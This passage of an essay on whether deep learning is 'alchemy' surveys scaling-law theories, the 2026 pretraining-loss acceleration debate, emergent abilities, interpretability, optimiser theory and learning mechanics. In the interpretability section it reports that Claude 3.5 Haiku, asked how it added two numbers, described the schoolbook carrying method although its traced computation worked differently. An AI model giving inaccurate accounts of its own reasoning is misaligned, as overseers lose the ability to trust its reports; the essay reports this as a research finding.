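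Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a different account in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that prediction consists of many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α). If a network learns the most common skills first and has room for n of them, the share of cases it still gets wrong is proportional to n^(−α). The network acquires each skill suddenly, but its total loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills. This account depends on skill frequencies following a power law, as word frequencies do.

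A third group of theories uses Rahimi and Recht's random features. Maloney, Roberts and Sully, in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), assumed that the variation in the data is spread over many directions whose importance declines as a power law. With random features, the test loss then follows a power law too. In their model, improvement eventually stops because the power law in the data ends. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) had observed that theories explained the power law but not this plateau. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), which borrows its methods from physics, also starts from data with a power-law distribution.

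All these explanations derive a regularity in the loss from an assumed regularity in the data. This is progress because people can measure data without training a network, but it doesn't explain why text or photographs have the regularity. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) looks at the training process instead, and reports that the loss falls more slowly when improvement on some examples begins to undo improvement on others. Engineers might be able to lower the loss without a larger model by reducing this conflict.

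### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, meaning the models after pretraining on text but before any further training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress for the industry and called pretraining "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than the methods built on top of it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which the models had not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. These figures are not comparable with the 1.94 for Chinchilla, because code is easier to predict than prose.

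Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published points for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests the opposite, that the curve should flatten if the recipe stays fixed and computation grows steadily. Training Chinchilla with ten times as much computation, divided equally between parameters and data, would have lowered its loss by 0.072. The next two tenfold increases would have lowered it by a further 0.051 and 0.036.

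Part of the bend may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new scheme needs 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and an equally good model would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Real progress in those years could then look like stagnation. The blog also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact, but calls this doubtful. It adds that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

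If the bend is real, it does not refute the scaling laws, because they relate loss to parameters, data and computation, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date. Raschka said he would love to see the same plot against training computation. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs. gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved quickly to larger runs. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the timing.

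The constants are also specific to a recipe, meaning a particular network design, optimiser and mixture of data. Hoffmann and colleagues urged later researchers to find methods with larger exponents. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained every combination of model design and public dataset from 2019 to 2025 to measure how much computation better recipes save. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They compared the models on simple tests because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Their largest runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla's.

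Hestness and colleagues found that better models lowered the curve without making it steeper. If that were always true, an improvement would help by about the same factor at every size. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help little or even do harm in small runs but help much more in large ones. Engineers who extrapolate from small runs would underestimate these improvements.

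Scaling laws are best read as holding for a fixed recipe. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than people usually assume. This suggests that recipes account for much of the recent progress. Engineers can use a scaling law to predict the results of scaling up the same recipe, but they still have to find the next improvement to it by trial, insight or luck.

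### From loss to abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall even as results on particular tasks get worse. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but did worse in four of them. In college mathematics it scored 32 per cent against Gopher's 37, though a gap of five questions in a hundred could be chance.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For instance, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy jumped in versions trained with more.

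Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 then succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. At 0.9 it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 0.99, 90 per cent. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its scores rose steadily instead of jumping. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

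Scoring methods explain much of the apparent suddenness of new abilities, but forecasting is still hard when the whole answer must be right, as with a sum or a working program. For an answer of 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.97 means success 5 per cent of the time, and 0.99 means 37 per cent, so a small error in forecasting per-token accuracy becomes a large error in forecasting success. Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same kind of data and found that those with equal loss did equally well on tests. On some tasks, models only guessed until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even when the score gave partial credit. If this holds, loss determines ability for a given training recipe, but researchers have to train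 a model past the threshold to find out where it is.

Attempts to forecast abilities have had mixed results. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicted a model's loss on a task, then converted it into accuracy. Using small models trained with 1 per cent of the target models' compute, it predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a wider range of published results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

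Reinforcement learning has since loosened the link further. In this second stage of training, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. It can add a great deal of ability without changing the base model's loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, with ability measured by Anthropic's own index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
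|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He still considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not a sufficient basis for a limit on AI development.

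The sharp bend in OpenAI's losses is also missing from two broad indices of ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use a long output, which loss on single tokens does not capture. The choice of ability test can also change the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, but not on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools.

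After the first groundbreaking results in mathematics had appeared, Pachocki linked them with a loss of about 0.76. He also forecast further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but did not name them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Looking inside the models

Mechanistic interpretability might provide the explanation that the curves lack, by showing how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was built from "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

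To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". After the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Rahimi and Recht had wanted this kind of experiment, in which researchers change one internal step and predict the result.

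The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation and did not explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. The successful quarter also may not be typical, since researchers tend to write about the cases they could follow.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler by training small language models with most weights held at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. In one task, the model must close a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer detects the opening mark and records its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end. These few parts still do the task when everything else is removed,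 and the model fails at it without them. This explanation is nearly complete, but it covers only one small skill, and such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability.

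## 2024 to 2026: how researchers now judge the charge

Few explanations are as complete as the one for closing quotation marks, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. They still use the word "alchemy". Kolter (2024) gave a keynote talk at a NeurIPS workshop, *Is this really science?*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "a lukewarm defense of alchemy". Rahimi appears not to have published a retrospective on the speech, but Recht has kept writing about its subject, mostly on a blog.

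### Recht on test sets and vitamins

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, attacked the textbook account of why models fail on new examples. The account starts from an equation for the squared error that a training method makes on average:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average. The equation always holds, but textbooks add that complex models have less bias and more variance, so engineers must trade one against the other. Recht objects that nothing in the equation makes one term rise when the other falls. For example, averaging ten models trained on separate datasets cuts the variance to a tenth without changing the bias, even though the combined model has ten times as many parameters.

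In another post, Recht lists lessons from a first machine-learning course that he now calls terrible advice. One is that a model that fits its training data perfectly will do badly on new data. Another is that checking a test set too often leads to overfitting. He recommends collecting as much data as possible, setting some aside as a test set, finding many models that fit the rest perfectly, and keeping the one with the lowest test error. He says this has worked since 1962.

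Recht has evidence on reusing the test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their models repeatedly against one held-out dataset, while a second one, used only once, decided the final ranking. Models overfitted to the first dataset should have scored lower on the second, but Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of a substantial drop.

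An old inequality suggests why the danger is smaller than students are taught. If someone picks k models before seeing any test scores, then with 95 per cent probability every model's measured error rate on n test examples is within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of its true error rate. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 2.5 points for ten thousand. But contestants look at their scores before building the next model, and the inequality does not cover that case, so the question needed an experiment.

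Recht had the same preference for experiments over theorems in 2017. However, *An Addendum to Alchemy* described alchemy as a methodology that produces practical results, and his four steps fit that description well. He admits that "a lot of magic" happens in the third step, because nobody has fully explained why models that fit their training data perfectly so often do well on new data. The recipe is good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't resolve the speech's complaint.

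Recht's procedure is also reliable only for data that resemble the test set. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. If all the photographs show cows in pastures, the procedure may well select a model that relies on grass to identify cows.

Recht comes closest to a retrospective in *For All The Cows* (2026), the last part of an essay on the discovery of vitamins. He writes that his research from 2015 to 2018 convinced him that machine learning "was lying to itself about its foundations". He turned to statistics for answers and found its foundations even more confused. He concludes from the history of vitamins that "discovery starts with a mess".

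In his main example, researchers in Wisconsin fed cows for years on corn, oats or wheat alone. The calves of the wheat-fed cows all died within a day, and the team never found out why. One member, Elmer McCollum, later blamed poor wheat and a lack of leaf in the feed, and called the team "inexcusably uncritical" of such details. By then he and Marguerite Davis had discovered vitamin A while working with a rat colony.

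The essay is more favorable to trial and error than the speech was, and it comes close to LeCun's view that invention precedes theory. But the cow experiments also illustrate what Rahimi and Recht had asked for, because the smaller, simpler experiment gave the clearer answer, and tighter control of the feed might have rescued the larger one.

### Optimisers that came without proofs

Recht also doubts the value of optimisation theory, the mathematics of methods such as gradient descent. Schmidt (2026) quotes Recht as saying "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything" in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML. Schmidt has worked on such theory for years, and in 2015 he thought it was about to merge with practice. He now says the gap between the two has become enormous.

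Adam began as a student's course project. The analysis in the original paper was wrong, and Adam does terribly on some simple functions, yet it is hard to beat on many tasks. Its successor AdamW, which changes how weights shrink during training, has become a standard choice. Conferences rejected the AdamW paper three times because, according to the final review, the earlier versions lacked theoretical justification. Muon, a newer alternative, came out of public contests to train a small language model as fast as possible.

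Network design has a similar history. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced SwiGLU, a component that many language models now use. Shazeer offered no explanation for its success, which he attributed to "divine benevolence".

LeCun had warned about reviewers rejecting working methods because they lacked theory, and the AdamW rejections are a small example. Rahimi and Recht would have accepted good experiments in place of theory, but those are scarce too. Schmidt lists many attempts to improve on Adam, most of which failed, and describes a huge literature of methods that work in their inventors' own papers. In one track of the 2024 AlgoPerf contest, the only entry that beat AdamW was a version of AdamW that handled step sizes differently.

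Schmidt nevertheless thinks that theory can answer common practical questions, starting with how long a step should be. Let g be the gradient, α the step size and L the fastest rate at which the gradient can change from place to place. After one step of gradient descent,

new loss ≤ old loss − α(1 − αL/2)‖g‖²

The loss therefore falls whenever α is below 2/L, and the guaranteed drop is largest at 1/L. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a random batch of B examples. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one example, the loss still falls on average as long as

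α < (2/L) · 1/(1 + σ²/(B‖g‖²))

Early in training the gradient is large and the noise hardly matters. Suppose that later σ² is 99 times ‖g‖². With one example per step, the limit on step size drops to 0.02/L. A batch of 100 raises it about 50-fold, to roughly 1/L. Engineers had found by experiment that a batch 100 times as large allows steps 100 times as long. The formula explains why this works when noise dominates and why it stops working, since no batch can raise the limit above 2/L.

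A similar calculation gives the most efficient batch size, which is proportional to σ²/ε, where ε is the error the engineer will accept. Schmidt cites his 2012 work with Michael Friedlander for this result and says recent experimental papers have rediscovered it.

He also partly explains Adam. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, only the gradient's sign is left, so every weight moves equally far. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second. This difference matters for language because most words are rare. Kunstner and colleagues, whose experiments Schmidt summarises, found that gradient descent learns rare words slowly, while Adam makes similar progress on rare and common ones.

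Adam usually has little advantage on images, so researchers built image datasets in which a few labels were common and most were rare. Adam did better on those too. They also varied the batch size. If Adam did better because it handled noise well, its advantage should have been largest with small batches, but it disappeared with small batches and grew with large ones. Rahimi had asked for experiments like these, which came almost a decade after Adam.

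The theory has a serious gap, however. For a neural network, L has no upper limit, so no fixed step size is safe everywhere. The local value of L also often rises during training until it reaches about 2/α, a behaviour known as the edge of stability. The step size therefore helps determine L, which the theory was supposed to use to set the step size. Schmidt admits that theorists have concentrated on models whose features stay fixed, and says they should have predicted the need for normalisation before engineers discovered it. His practical advice is still to pick a schedule for shrinking the step size during training and tune it.

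Recht's "anything" is too strong, since the batch-size result could have saved engineers some experiments. But most of Schmidt's examples explain choices engineers had already made.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). The group includes Jacot, who introduced the NTK, and Michaud, who proposed the theory of scaling based on separate skills. They concede that engineers still find their methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they think a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict overall quantities such as the loss, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Like LeCun, they cite the steam engine as a technology that came before its theory.

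Their evidence includes infinite-width limits, scaling laws and μP. They add that different networks often learn similar representations, and that mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.

One of these is the deep linear network, the type in Rahimi's first example. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting weights, its training splits into separate problems, one for each direction in which the target matrix stretches its inputs. Take one direction with target strength s, and let the two layers contribute equal weights a and b. Their product u = ab then changes at the rate

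du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up and levels off at s. Starting from u = 0.0001, a direction of strength 1 gets halfway to its target in 4.6 units of time. A direction of strength 0.01 takes about 230, or 50 times as long. The network therefore learns strong directions first and can seem stuck before it learns the weak ones. The result was three years old when Rahimi showed his stalled network, but it relies on specially aligned starting weights, which random initialisation does not produce.

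Simon and colleagues also repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which changing the scale of a network's output switches feature learning on or off. They train a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grow during training and line up with the three units' directions. When they multiply the output by 30, the loss still falls but the hidden weights barely move, as in the NTK limit.

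Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning's success is recent and that little effort has gone into such a theory so far, in answer to those who say theorists have had decades to produce one. They think partial theories could explain a language model's behaviour at different scales, but do not expect one theory to cover everything about it. Others say the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think the two would complement each other.

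The LessWrong post *Quick Paper Review* says that proponents of learning mechanics argue better that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful, but the reviewer was not convinced of any of these claims. According to the reviewer, theorists have mostly explained known results. The main exception is μP, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a toy model. Learning mechanics also does not try to work out what any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one.

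The reviewer partly retracted this a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after learning that μP was not one brilliant person's invention. Greg Yang had built on earlier work at Google about how signals travel through layers with random weights. The reviewer now credited this tradition with cumulative progress and predictions confirmed in practice. The retraction concerns where μP came from and adds no second application to the list. The reviewer still says that nobody has established why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular designs work or which features a network will learn.

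A commenter on an earlier post by the same reviewer, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, compared today's deep learning theory to physics before the Second World War, which explained the sun only in part but was on the right track. The reviewer replied that those physicists already knew a great deal. They knew from spectral lines that the sun contains hydrogen and helium. They also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than one helium nucleus, which pointed to the source of the sun's energy. Deep learning has scaling laws, which resemble the relation between the mass and brightness of stars, but only a rudimentary account of the mechanism that makes networks capable.

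The reviewer describes the present more accurately than the other side of this exchange, but the reviewer's view is weaker as a forecast, because networks are much easier to study than stars. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient and repeat a training run at will. Nothing about the process is hidden, so the obstacle is its complexity.

### Whether "alchemy" is the right word

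Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides rigor into three kinds: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (methods that produce knowledge and understanding), and operational (testing and safeguards that make a system work reliably). In these terms, Rahimi and Recht asked mostly for epistemic rigor, while Recht's four steps for choosing a model are operational.

Nguyen thinks the label "alchemy" needs a closer look, because medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete explanations and nobody calls them alchemy. This objection is fair, but Nguyen also names two respects in which deep learning is worse off. First, scientists in mature fields can usually tell at what level to look for an answer, such as the cell or the atom. When a network makes a mistake, the cause may lie in single units, the interaction of layers, the training data or the optimiser, and engineers often cannot tell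 which. Second, the features that networks learn are hard to interpret, unlike the mass and spin of an electron.

The comparison with medicine also depends on how good the tests are. Doctors can trust a drug that nobody fully understands if trials have tested it on patients like their own. Nguyen says operational rigor also takes the place of understanding in AI, but describes many weaknesses in the tests. Test questions leak into training data, models learn shortcuts, and a small change in the choice of tasks can change how the models rank.

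Progress has still been fast, Nguyen argues, because engineers can train a system directly on the kind of score they use to judge it. Practical and ethical constraints prevent doctors from improving treatments this way.

Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values of their designers or serve humanity. Testing can show what a system is able to do, but alignment also depends on what it must never do. A model that passes 10,000 safety tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.03 per cent, which would mean 300 failures in a million daily uses. That estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, and people who want to misuse a model will look for cases that the tests missed. Nguyen concludes that developers of very capable systems need to understand them well enough to anticipate bad objectives. Rahimi made much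 the same argument about health care and civic debate.

LeCun has become a prominent critic of current AI, but he doubts what the systems can do, whereas Rahimi complained that people did not know why they worked. Nguyen cites a 2024 interview in which LeCun said that AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat, because they could not plan or reason well and did not understand the world. He could consistently hold in 2017 that engineers need not wait for a theory and in 2024 that they were building the wrong kind of machine.

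Nguyen notes that models can now solve research-level problems in mathematics, though they still make some elementary mistakes. Such results count against LeCun's doubts about reasoning, but they do not explain how the models solve the problems.
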